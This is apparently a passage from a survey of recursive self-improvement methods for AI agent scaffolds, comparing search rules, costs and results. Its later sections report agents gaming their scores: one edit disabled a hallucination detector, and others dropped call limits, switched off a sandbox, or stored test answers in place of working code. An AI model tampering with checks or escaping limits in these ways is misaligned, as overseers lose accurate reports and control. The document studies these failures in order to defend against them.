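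*RRSI*, short for regularized recursive self-improvement (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026), deals with noise more directly. In machine learning, regularization limits a model so that it can't fit every chance pattern in its training data. RRSI places comparable limits on the search, but the improver may still change any part of the scaffold.

The first limit is a shrinking budget for the number of edits in one candidate. In round t of T, the budget is

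b = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

rounded to a whole number. With a maximum of 4, a minimum of 1 and 20 rounds, a candidate may combine four edits at the start, two or three halfway through and one near the end. Large candidates can discover edits that only work together, while single edits make it clear what caused a change in the score.

Before testing, a critic (another call to a language model) reads the changed code and rejects candidates that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the search tasks. Rejecting them at this stage means they never get inflated scores that later rounds might try to build on.

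The program also measures noise by testing the unedited scaffold repeatedly to see how far apart its scores can be. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they differed by up to 3 passes in 178 attempts. A candidate is rejected if it scores below the best so far by more than this margin. If it gains more than the margin, it may use up to 10% more tokens, plus another 25% for each additional pass. If its gain is within the margin, it must use fewer tokens or introduce a new kind of component to be accepted.

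In the first round of that search, for example, two candidates made the agent check its work before finishing. The program accepted the one that gained 7 passes and rejected the other because it gained only 3, which was within the noise, and used 26.1% more tokens.

Finally, a pruner finds types of component whose recent edits have brought no gain and lists them for the improver to remove. If progress stalls for three rounds, the program reserves one of its two candidates for a part of the scaffold that no edit has touched. This addresses the tendency of improvers to fall back on rewording prompts, which Ursekar and colleagues observed.

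Xia and colleagues tested the effect of the limits by switching them off. The search used 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, with Claude Opus 4.8 in every role. The second-to-last column is the average over three other office-work benchmarks that the search did not use.

| Version | Search tasks | Held-out legal tasks | Other benchmarks | Million tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
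| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| No limits | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Limits on proposals only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Limits on acceptance only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The search without limits did best on the search tasks but gained almost nothing on other benchmarks. RRSI gained the least on the search tasks and the most on the other benchmarks, including 4.7 points on JobBench, its largest gain outside the search tasks. A second complete run averaged 43.7 on the three benchmarks, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky search.

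The edits help explain the difference. On the same legal tasks, Meta-Harness added a 730-word working method that mirrored the benchmark's grading scheme. RRSI kept one extra check for coverage and depth, plus three small programs that read the finished file and list omissions, such as a figure from the source documents. Those programs are useful for almost any written deliverable.

RRSI's largest gain came on the tasks that guided the search. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the base model, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose 14.1 points, from 64.6% to 78.7%. The score on SWE-bench Verified, which the search never used, rose 2.2 points. With Opus 4.8, the gains were 6.0 and 1.8 points.

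It is less clear which limits matter. In the coding run, the critic screened 38 candidates and rejected one, because the edit changed a component other than the one declared. Xia and colleagues switched off the limits in groups, so their test doesn't isolate the critic's effect. The critic may do little when the improver is already told to write general edits.

This testing takes a lot of compute. In the legal run, the program tested 32 candidates and accepted 4. At 240 agent runs per candidate, the testing took 7,680 runs, or 1,920 for each accepted edit. If every run used as many tokens as the starting scaffold, the total would be about 12 billion tokens.

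The rule also rejects any candidate that scores clearly below the best one, including temporary drops like the two that occurred on the way to the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. RRSI follows a single line of versions, so it can't return to a rejected candidate. When the rule is too strict, the log shows many rounds in a row with no accepted edit. A builder can then retest the best version to check whether its score was lucky.

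### Edits made during a task

Live-SWE-agent, which the survey by Ren and colleagues covers, changes its own tools while it works on a task. If it has to trace a setting through hundreds of files, for example, it could write a small search script and use it straight away. The builder doesn't have to search over versions of the agent, and so needs no search tasks or archive. The tool also fits the problem, because the agent wrote it for that problem.

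Making tools during each task replaces the cost of an upfront search with a cost per task. If toolmaking adds $0.50 to every task, it takes 44,000 tasks to spend as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 search. This makes it cheaper for most users, but the extra time per task may matter more to them than the money.

Tests written before a tool existed don't show whether the tool is correct. A script that silently skips some files can mislead the agent for the rest of the task, and the resulting wrong answer may look like an ordinary mistake. Reviewers can find this kind of failure in the logs. Typical signs are that the agent spends most of its steps repairing its own tools, or that its script and a standard command give different results.

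The improvement is lost if the program discards the tool when the task ends, but if it keeps the tool for later tasks, the builder must again decide which edits to keep, with evidence from only one task.

### Keeping edits without scoring them

Ren and colleagues designed ELITE to make lasting edits to an agent's source code, searching without task scores. In each round, a model reads the code, writes seven edited versions and combines the changes it judges compatible.

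Combining versions can keep improvements that choosing a single version would lose. In one case, two of the seven versions had changed the shell tool. The first reported whether a command had failed but timed out when the output was very long. The second returned long output in full but didn't report failures. The combined tool returned all 100,000 lines of a test output with the correct error code.

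In another case, reading the code revealed a fault. One version had changed the editor to replace the closest match when it couldn't find the exact text. Asked to change `timeout_s`, which wasn't in the file, it changed `timeout_ms` instead. The combined version tolerates only differences in trailing spaces. A benchmark score might not have revealed this fault, which does harm only when the model misremembers a name.

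ELITE's searches with DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 4.9 hours and cost $8 on average, compared with $30 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and $45 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. In one run of ten rounds, the program accepted five new versions, at about $1.60 each. Three rounds failed before the model could combine anything, and the checks rejected the combined version in the other two.

Those checks show only that the agent runs, follows the rules for calling tools and has changed only permitted files. They can also be wrong. In the same run, they rejected seven of the 48 separate versions, six because of a faulty type check.

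Two of the five accepted updates in that run lowered the score when the researchers tested them afterwards. Nobody would have known this during a real search, because the method doesn't produce a score. Most of the rise from 60.0% to 86.7% came from the first update, which reached 81.7%. After that first repair of a weak seed agent, a builder should be less confident that the next accepted version is an improvement.

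The researchers also tried a variant that tested the seven versions on 30 tasks and kept the best. It scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, against 85.6% for ELITE, but did worse than ELITE on two benchmarks not used in the search, with 70.0% against 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 62.0% against 69.3% on Polyglot. The variant ran only once, and the percentages fit samples of 50 tasks, so the gap on SWE-bench Verified is less than two tasks. However, its Polyglot score was slightly below the seed agent's 64.0%, a sign that using scores in the search had favoured edits that suited SWE-bench Pro.

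### What a kept edit costs

The methods differ in what they keep, so their costs are only roughly comparable. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines keep almost every working version, so the cost per edit tried is the more useful figure for them.

| Rule | Cost | Feedback it needs | Guard against regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted archive (Darwin Gödel Machine) | About 32 task runs and $1.80 per edit tried | Task scores and logs of failed tasks | Older versions remain available as parents |
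| Best so far (SICA) | A benchmark test of every version | Task scores and records of earlier versions | The best version stays until another outscores it |
| Descendants' results (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | About 14 task runs and $0.50 per edit tried | Passes and failures, a few tasks at a time | Weak branches get fewer edits |
| Regression test (Self-Harness) | 128 task runs per edit tried on Terminal-Bench, more per accepted edit | Passes and failures, plus traces | Neither set of tasks may lose passes |
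| Limits on the search (RRSI) | About 1,920 task runs per accepted edit on legal tasks | Scores, traces, token counts and repeated tests of the starting scaffold | Noise margin, critic and pruner |
| Edits during a task (Live-SWE-agent) | Extra work on every task | Whatever the task itself returns | None between tasks |
| No scoring (ELITE) | No task runs, about $1.60 per accepted version | Whether the code runs and passes basic checks | Only the basic checks |

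The dollar figures come from Ren and colleagues' runs with one inexpensive model and would be far higher with a frontier model. Task runs also vary widely in token use. A legal task can take more than a million tokens, and a short coding exercise takes only a small fraction of that.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule makes good use of many test runs, so it suits cases where each run is cheap. When runs are expensive, it makes sense to fix obvious problems first by reading the code, as ELITE does, and to measure task scores only once the agent works reasonably well. An agent that people already rely on needs a regression test before each change, with a margin for noise like RRSI's. Testing the unchanged agent three or four times before the search shows how much its score varies without any edits, and a gain smaller than that variation is not a good reason to keep an edit.

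## Rewriting the program that makes the improvements

A rule for deciding which edits to keep can only choose among the edits that the improver proposes. If those are poor, a better rule won't help much, so some researchers have treated the improver as another program to improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this only partly, since its agents write their own edits but the step in which o1 diagnoses problems stays fixed.

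A search for a better improver needs a way to score each one. An agent's score is the share of tasks it solves, but an improver solves no tasks itself, so the search has to let it improve other programs and then test those programs.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) defines an improver I as a program that takes a program s, a utility function u that scores such programs, and a language model L, and returns a new program I(u, s, L). The first version, called the seed improver, shows the model the program and a description of the utility, asks for several better versions, tests them and returns the best.

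The meta-utility of an improver is the average score of the programs it returns over a set D of tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

Suppose one improver turns two starting programs into versions that score 70 and 60, and another produces versions that score 55 and 65. Their meta-utilities are 65 and 60, so the first is the better improver. The meta-utility has the same form as any other utility, because it takes a program and returns a number. The improver can therefore work on its own source code, with no special machinery:

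```python
# improve a program that solves puzzles
solver_1   = improver_0(puzzle_score, solver_0, model)

# improve the improver: same function, its own code as input
improver_1 = improver_0(meta_utility, improver_0_code, model)

# the new improver carries out the next round
improver_2 = improver_1(meta_utility, improver_1_code, model)
```

The number of programs to score multiplies at each level. If an improver writes eight candidate programs for each of five tasks, evaluating that improver once means scoring 40 programs, and choosing among eight new improvers means scoring 320. The method therefore needs tasks that a computer can score quickly.

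Zelikman and colleagues chose a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program sees labeled strings of ten 0s and 1s. Each label records whether certain unknown positions hold an odd number of 1s, but a few labels are wrong. The program must label new strings, and guessing gets about half of them right. With GPT-4 as the model, the average meta-utility on fresh puzzles rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement.

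They then took one of the better evolved improvers and ran it on five other problems, without further changes. These are the average scores of the programs:

| Problem | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the evolved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
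| Splitting a network in two (maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

This is evidence of a better improver, because the starting programs were the same and only the improver differed. GPT-4 also couldn't have written tricks for the parity puzzle into the improver, because its prompts during self-improvement didn't include the puzzle.

Some of the gain may come from using more of the allowed budget. The seed improver generates one set of candidates and stops. A hand-written loop that kept improving its best attempt until the budget ran out scored 64.2% on the parity puzzle, compared with about 61% for the seed. Zelikman and colleagues did not run that loop on the five new problems, so their table doesn't show how much of the gain on those problems came from a better improvement strategy and how much from using more of the budget.

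### What GPT-4 changed, and what weaker models broke

The most common change was beam search, in which the improver keeps a list of its best attempts and builds on several of them. GPT-4 also wrote improvers that worked on one function of the program at a time. Others borrowed from simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse version but does so less often as the search goes on. Many of the genetic algorithms GPT-4 proposed were useless because they changed random characters, which usually breaks a program. Researchers published several similar designs after GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, so it probably wasn't copying those papers.

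GPT-3.5 achieved an improvement of at least 3% in only 3 of 25 runs. Its ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. Mixtral, an open-weight model, mostly made harmless changes such as better documentation, but its scores still declined slowly.

The meta-utility can give an acceptable score to an improver that is bad at improving its own code. One of GPT-3.5's failed improvers had a small chance of replacing bits of text in each line of a program. This did little harm to the short puzzle programs used for scoring, but it damaged the improver's own, much longer code.

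Other runs got stuck. When most proposed changes made things worse, an improver that returned its input unchanged could score highest. Such an improver returns itself when called on its own code, which ends the search. The Self-Taught Optimizer keeps only one improver at a time, so it has no archive of earlier improvers to fall back on.

These models are three years old, and current ones write far better code. A builder should check that the base model can edit the improver reliably before letting it do so, because mistakes in the improver affect every later edit.

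### Editing a program while it runs

The Self-Taught Optimizer replaces its improver between rounds, whereas *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) changes its own code in memory while it is running. Python allows this through monkey patching, in which a program replaces one of its own functions as it runs.

If π is the code that solves tasks, I the code that improves it and r the latest score, an ordinary search with a fixed improver computes

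πₜ₊₁ = I(πₜ, rₜ)

Gödel Agent also takes a written goal g and can update both parts:

πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)

At each step, the model can read its current code, test the task-solving part on validation questions, rewrite any function or start another round. If a new function crashes, the model receives the error message in the next step.

Yin and colleagues compared Gödel Agent with Meta Agent Search on the same four benchmarks, using GPT-3.5 to answer the questions and GPT-4o to make the edits. Gödel Agent scored 64.2% on multilingual mathematics, compared with 53.4% for Meta Agent Search. On the other three benchmarks, the scores differed by 0.3 to 1.5 points, which is about the margin of error or less. A full run over all four benchmarks cost about $15 with Gödel Agent and $300 with Meta Agent Search.

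Changing the running program is risky. In 100 trials on the mathematics benchmark, the score dropped temporarily in 92, and 14 ended with a lower score than the starting agent's. Four stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code that makes further edits. A builder can keep such a crash from ending the trial by saving the old improver to disk and restarting from it. A search with an archive already does this.

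The agents got better at their tasks, but the results don't show that the improver itself got better. In one run on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the agent stopped asking a language model after six failed attempts and wrote an ordinary search program that solved every puzzle. An improver that couldn't change itself could have written that program too. In other runs, the agent did edit its improvement code, for example to analyse error messages in more detail. Yin and colleagues removed the starting tools one at a time to see which ones mattered, but they didn't compare the system with a version whose improver stayed fixed.

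### One program for both jobs

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does make that comparison. The project, done largely at Meta, extends the Darwin Gödel Machine and has the same first author. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and an improver, which can edit the whole program, including itself. The system keeps the archive but drops o1's diagnosis step.

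The starting program is deliberately simple. The task agent makes one model call. The improver has a shell, an editor and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. It also gets the location of earlier results and the number of iterations left.

Parent selection works as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that the midpoint of the sigmoid is the average of the three best scores in the archive. This keeps the curve steep near the top scores as they rise, without manual adjustment.

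| Area | What the task agent does | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solves Polyglot exercises | The full benchmark |
| Paper review | Predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper | 100 other papers |
| Robot rewards | Writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot to walk | A reward for a new goal, raising the robot's body as high as possible |
| Mathematics grading | Grades solutions to Olympiad problems on a four-step scale | 100 other solutions |

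On the full Polyglot benchmark, the median score of five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a little below the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports a possible leak in the Polyglot experiment, because the released code left the project's version history where the agent could read it. The Hyperagents team confirmed the problem, but the older models in the published runs may not have exploited it.

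Paper review and robot rewards, which each run optimised together for 100 iterations, are the better test, because skill at these tasks doesn't make an agent better at editing code. These are median scores on the final tests, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.00 (0.00–0.51) | 0.000 (0.000–0.090) |
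| Darwin Gödel Machine, diagnosis prompt rewritten by hand for these areas | 0.59 (0.57–0.65) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents, fixed improver | 0.00 (0.00–0.13) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.00 (0.00–0.56) | 0.116 (0.000–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, full system | 0.71 (0.59–0.75) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The starting agent scored 0 on paper review because the grader couldn't read the format of its answers. One evolved agent accepted 99% of the papers and still got 49% right, so roughly the first 50 points come from giving a readable answer. About 20 more come from the judgement that the system learned.

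The fixed improver apparently failed to correct even the format in most runs. This makes the gap between it and the full system look enormous, but the gap reflects the one-sentence instruction as much as it reflects self-editing. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, for which people wrote proper instructions, came close to the full system, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. Hyperagents seems to have saved its builders the work of writing a good improver for each area.

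In the robot task, a reward for height alone produces a robot that stands as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. The hand-adapted system often got stuck there, while the full system's agents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump.

### Does an evolved improver help somewhere new?

An improver might do well only because it has picked up facts about paper review and robots. To test for this, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved evolved hyperagents to mathematics grading, which had not been used to evolve them.

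Their measure is called improvement@k. The improver gets a starting task agent and k iterations to produce better ones, and it may not change itself during that time. The result is the test score of the best new agent, chosen by its validation score, minus the test score of the starting agent. With k = 50, they tested four combinations, five runs each:

| Carried over from the earlier runs | Gain in each run | Median |
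|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

This is the clearest evidence in this group of papers that a search can produce a better improver. The evolved improver did as well with the starting agent as with the evolved agent, and its worst run nearly matched the best run without the evolved improver.

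The size of the gain is less informative because the starting agents again scored 0 due to the answer format. An improver that had learned to check the format first would quickly gain much of the 0.62. When the full system started from scratch on mathematics grading and could keep editing its improver, it reached 0.61 after 200 iterations. The version with a transferred start reached 0.64, which was not significantly different. The evolved improver gave a large head start, but a longer search from scratch mostly closed the gap.

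Improving an agent that is already good is a harder test. ProofAutoGrader, a grader written by people, had an accuracy of 56.1% on the full grading benchmark. A transferred improver started from this grader and raised its accuracy to 60.1% over 200 iterations, mainly by making it better at recognizing partly correct solutions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report no run in which the original improver started from the same grader, so the four-point gain can't be credited to the evolved improver.

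The improvers had mostly gained ways to keep records. They had written a log of each generation's scores and a file of notes. In one note, an improver wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next step should combine them. In another, an improver attributed a later drop to 52% to over-correction. The improvers had also added a check that warns when nearly all answers are the same. Meta-Harness gives its improver a full history from the start, so a builder can provide much of this without a search by supplying a score log and a place for notes.

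### What it costs to score an improver

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 100 iterations of self-editing use about 33 million tokens, and that testing one agent on 100 grading tasks uses 0.11 million. At those rates, measuring an improver once with 50 iterations takes about 22 million tokens, 200 times as many as scoring one task agent, and five repeats take 1,000 times as many. Repeats are necessary because chance affects each run. In the "Nothing" row, all five runs began with the same program, yet one gained 0.13 and three gained nothing.

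The method soon becomes impractical on expensive tasks. Comparing two improvers with five searches each would cost around $220,000 if each search cost as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run.

Hyperagents contains a cheaper measure that reuses a finished search. To pick which agents to transfer, the researchers gave each agent i a growth score:

G(i) = average over its descendants j of (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^d

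Here α is an agent's score and d is the number of generations between i and j. If an agent scores 0.50, its child 0.60, its grandchild 0.70 and its great-grandchild 0.55, the three terms are 0.060, 0.072 and 0.011, and G, their average, is about 0.048. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also looks at descendants, but it counts their successes, while this formula measures how far their scores rise above their ancestor's and gives less weight to gains in later generations.

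Growth scores are biased toward agents that scored low by bad luck, because their descendants' scores return to normal and look like improvements. Retesting the few agents with the highest growth scores would catch most such cases. An agent's growth score also includes gains made by its descendants' improvers, which may have changed from its own. Growth scores are a reasonable way to choose candidates for the full test, but they can't replace it.

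### Changing the search while it runs

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, avoid running a separate search for each improver. Their system, AEVO, adds a coding agent that monitors a search and edits the search procedure. If the procedure is a fixed loop like AFlow's, the agent might change how the loop chooses parents or summarises failures. If the procedure is another coding agent, the monitoring agent rewrites that agent's instructions, tools and notes.

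The work alternates between two phases. In the first, the watching agent reads the history of candidates, scores, failures and costs, edits the procedure, and sets how many iterations to run and when to stop. In the second, the edited procedure runs and produces several new candidates. If the candidates are repetitive or keep crashing, the watching agent can end the phase early and edit the procedure again.

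On Terminal-Bench and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, AEVO scored on average 26% higher than the strongest of five other methods, which included GEPA and the Darwin Gödel Machine. This gain is relative, so if the strongest rival scored 50%, AEVO would score 63%. On three optimisation problems, AEVO matched or beat its rivals, including Hyperagents, with the same number of iterations.

The design takes much less compute than scoring every improver with its own search, but it gives weaker evidence about each change. The second version of a procedure starts from the candidates that the first version found, so it may do well because those candidates were already good, or poorly only because the easy gains are gone. Testing whether an edited procedure is better would require running the old and new versions from the same starting point.

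AEVO's watching agent follows human-written instructions that the search does not edit. Another agent could edit those instructions, but then its own instructions would be fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues cite this regress as a reason to put the improver inside the program it edits.

### What has to stay fixed

As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the tasks and the scoring have to stay out of the program's reach. Hyperagents can't touch the evaluator or the task data, and AEVO runs its evaluator where neither the watching agent nor the searching agent can read it or write scores. Resource limits also have to be enforced from outside the program, because in the Self-Taught Optimizer's early trials, improvers that ignored their call limits scored better and were selected.

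The base model has to stay the same too. Yin and colleagues also ran Gödel Agent without restrictions, and its mathematics score rose from 64.2% to 90.6%, mainly because the agent had started sending questions to GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5. That edit is sensible for someone who just wants correct answers, but we learn nothing from it about the scaffold or the improver.

Computation is harder to hold constant. Hyperagents counts iterations, but an evolved improver may make more model calls in each one, up to a time limit. It could run a small search inside a single iteration. A fair comparison would give the old and new improvers the same number of tokens, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues leave for future work.

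Agents can be allowed to rewrite the rule for choosing parents, but there is little evidence yet that this helps. In a side experiment, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues started with random selection and let the agents rewrite it. In every run, the agents soon replaced it with a formula that favours high scores and adds a bonus for agents with few children, and later versions grew more complicated. The average final score over paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the rewritten rule and 0.532 with the hand-written one, but none of these differences was statistically significant. An agent that controls parent selection could also favour its own branch regardless of its scores, so for now a builder has good reason to keep the hand-written rule.

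## Stopping the agent from gaming its own score

A search keeps edits that raise the agent's score, even if they don't make the agent better at its work. Some of these edits interfere with the measurement, and others store the answers to the tests. Both are reward hacking. Overfitting differs because the edit does make the agent better at the search tasks, but at little else.

Self-editing agents are prone to the first problem because the code that does the work is often in the same folder as the code that records it. A side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine shows how this happens.

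### Tests that never ran

The experiment began with a fault in the base model. When a conversation grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without making the call. In one log that Zhang and colleagues published, the model listed six passing tests for Django's database code, with a running time of 0.001 seconds and an explanation of what each test had checked, but no test had run. According to Sakana AI, the invented log became part of the model's context, so the model later treated its code change as tested.

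The researchers then used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a scaffold that fixed the fault. To detect invented calls, they had the agent's code write markers into the log for each real tool call. A model that imitates earlier tool calls copies the markers too, so a separate function checked the model's own text for them.

Each agent attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, since an agent that invents output on one task will probably do it on others. An agent earned up to one point on a task if the log contained no invented output. Only then could it earn up to one more, if the model used a tool in every call. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0. The search ran for 150 iterations, compared with 80 in the main experiment.

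One agent scored 1.67, which would be consistent with full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool calls to make invented ones easier to recognise, then tried several remedies, such as deleting the text of an invented call. This keeps a false result from misleading the model later, but it doesn't make the model run the tests.

Another agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 only two edits after the seed agent. The second edit replaced the marked log entries with a record in a different format. This removed the markers from the log, so the function found none in the model's text and reported no invented calls, even though the model was still inventing them. The instructions had explicitly forbidden changing the markers.

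The comments in the new code describe a format change and don't mention the score, so it's hard to tell whether the model was trying to cheat. Its intent doesn't affect the search, because an edit that disables the detector gets the same score whether it was careless or deliberate.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking function from the agents while they edited themselves. Hacking was more frequent when the function was visible, though they don't give rates. Hiding it wasn't enough, because the function depended on markers that the agent's own code wrote. It would be safer for the program that executes the commands to record the tool calls where the agent can't alter them. A check could then compare the calls in the model's text with the ones that actually ran.

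### Limits that disappear

The Self-Taught Optimizer had a similar weakness, because its early improvers scored better when they ignored their call limits. Zelikman and colleagues first wrote those limits into the prompt inside the seed improver, and later versions of the improver often left them out for "simplification". In at least one case, the improver tried to create a new connection to the model with a larger allowance. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the improver could read but was not editing.

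They also measured how often a model would turn off a sandbox. The function that ran the candidate programs had a setting that restricted what those programs could do. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each wrote 10,000 independent revisions of the seed improver, and a text search counted those that turned the setting off or ran code directly. In a second version of the test, a comment beside the setting warned against changing it.

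| Model | Sandbox bypassed, no warning | Sandbox bypassed, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12% | 0.17% |

The warning made no statistically significant difference. Where the models explained the change, they gave reasons such as efficiency.

These rates are per revision, and a search tries many revisions. At GPT-4's rate, a search that tried 80 revisions would have about a 29% chance of producing at least one that bypassed the sandbox. Current models may do this more or less often, but even a low rate matters in a long search. The text search for bypasses would also miss any written in a less obvious way.

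A scoring error in the same project inflated a score without any attempt to get around a limit. One revised program returned its predictions in an unexpected shape, so the scoring formula counted far more matches than there were questions and gave an "accuracy" of over 1000%. A check that rejects impossible scores would catch this error, but the same kind of mistake could also produce a believable score, such as 70%, that the check would miss.

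### Answers stored in the program

A program can also get a high score by memorising the test answers, even when the evaluator works as intended. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far scores on visible tests overstate the quality of the software that agents write. Its 30 tasks range from a small parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and a set of tests that check each feature separately. A hidden set of tests combines the same features, as a real user would. The gap between the two pass rates is the paper's measure of reward hacking.

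One task was to write a C compiler. During the search, OpenAI's Codex agent produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version replaced it with a 2,900-line table of the expected outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected the table because it compared versions only by their visible scores.

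Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the hidden ones because its parts did not share information about the tables. That is closer to an unfinished program than to cheating, but both widen the gap between visible and hidden test scores.

In a self-editing agent, the stored answers would end up in the scaffold, for example as a prompt that mentions a particular search task or a tool with a special case for one project's files. A text search for task names could miss subtler hints, such as the working method that Meta-Harness added for legal tasks, which followed the grading scheme.

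### How often scores rise without a real gain

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (ICLR 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement) measured reward hacking over thousands of runs, covering three frontier models and five agent configurations. The agents repeatedly rewrote programs to improve a score, but did not rewrite their own scaffolds. Some worked on GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors, using tasks from KernelBench. Others worked on optimisation problems from programming contests, using ALE-Bench.

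*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested agents that could see only a public set of evaluations, and used a hidden set to represent the real goal. On KernelBench, 73.8% of optimisations improved the public score without improving the hidden one, as did 46.8% on ALE-Bench. A higher public score was therefore usually misleading on KernelBench, though not always because the agent had cheated, since these figures also include overfitting and chance.

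The share of runs with reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100. This may be because the easy real improvements run out, while the search still rewards anything that raises the public score.

SpecBench supports the same conclusion. The typical gap between scores on visible and hidden tests never closed during the search, and the worst gaps widened in several settings. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies tested, including one that refined a single version and one that explored a tree of versions. Larger programs also tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though with a lot of scatter.

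Showing the agent more tests doesn't always reduce gaming. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. More tests seem to help when the agent could do the work but had no reason to, and may do harm when the work is too hard for it.

### Side effects that no task measures

An edit can also raise the score legitimately but damage something the score doesn't measure. Safety limits are part of the control logic, so a self-editing agent can usually change them too. For example, an agent might ask for permission before it deletes files. On an automatic benchmark, nobody answers, and asking uses up a turn. Removing the question would probably raise the score, so a search would keep that edit.

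That example is hypothetical, but the Self-Taught Optimizer lost its written call limits in much the same way. Stored notes carry a related risk. An agent that learns from benchmark tasks, where mistakes do no harm, may record that it can skip a backup and then skip one on a real server.

Zhang and colleagues found no harmful behaviour in the agents from their main runs, and most of the edits they reviewed were meant to improve coding. But SWE-bench and Polyglot don't test whether an agent stays within its permissions, so a gradual loss of caution would not have shown up in the scores. The researchers warn that a loop guided by benchmarks that leave out safety could amplify such problems over generations.

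A builder can test for this with a fixed set of tasks where the agent should stop, ask or refuse. The builder could run the seed agent and every kept version on these tasks to see whether the behaviour is weakening, and the search could reject any edit that loses a pass, as Self-Harness does with ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues also suggest including a component that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system.

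### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

The first defence, a protected evaluator, has to keep the tests, the scoring function, the logs that function reads, the limits on time and model calls, and the sandbox switch outside the code that the agent can edit. The hallucination experiment protected the scoring function but left the log exposed. Tracing the score back to its inputs before a search shows whether the agent's code writes any of them.

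*Co-Evolving Model Weights, Harness, and Task Solutions* points out that evaluators written by people can be incomplete, and that a model optimising a score may exploit the gaps. This can happen even if the agent can't edit the evaluator. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for making GPU kernels faster, some agents' programs computed a result during the correctness check, saved it, and reused it in the timed run. The benchmark's developers now repeat the correctness check with random inputs and clear the processor's cache before each timed run. These measures close known loopholes, but a new one would probably go unnoticed until somebody looked into a suspicious score.

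### Testing on unseen tasks

Hidden tests catch stored answers, since a table of outputs is useless on a new input. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that uses such tests when rewriting a research agent. The agent's job is to improve code against a measurable target. It sees a public score while it works, but AIDE² evaluates it by its solutions' scores on private data, and keeps a rewrite only if the average private score beats the best so far. Every agent gets the same dollar budget for model calls and running its solutions, so none can score higher by outspending the others.

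Over eight days, the search tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The researchers then measured reward hacking on GPU kernel tasks, which the search had not used. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. A plausible reason is that an agent that optimizes for the public score tends to return solutions that do badly on private data, so the search rejects that agent.

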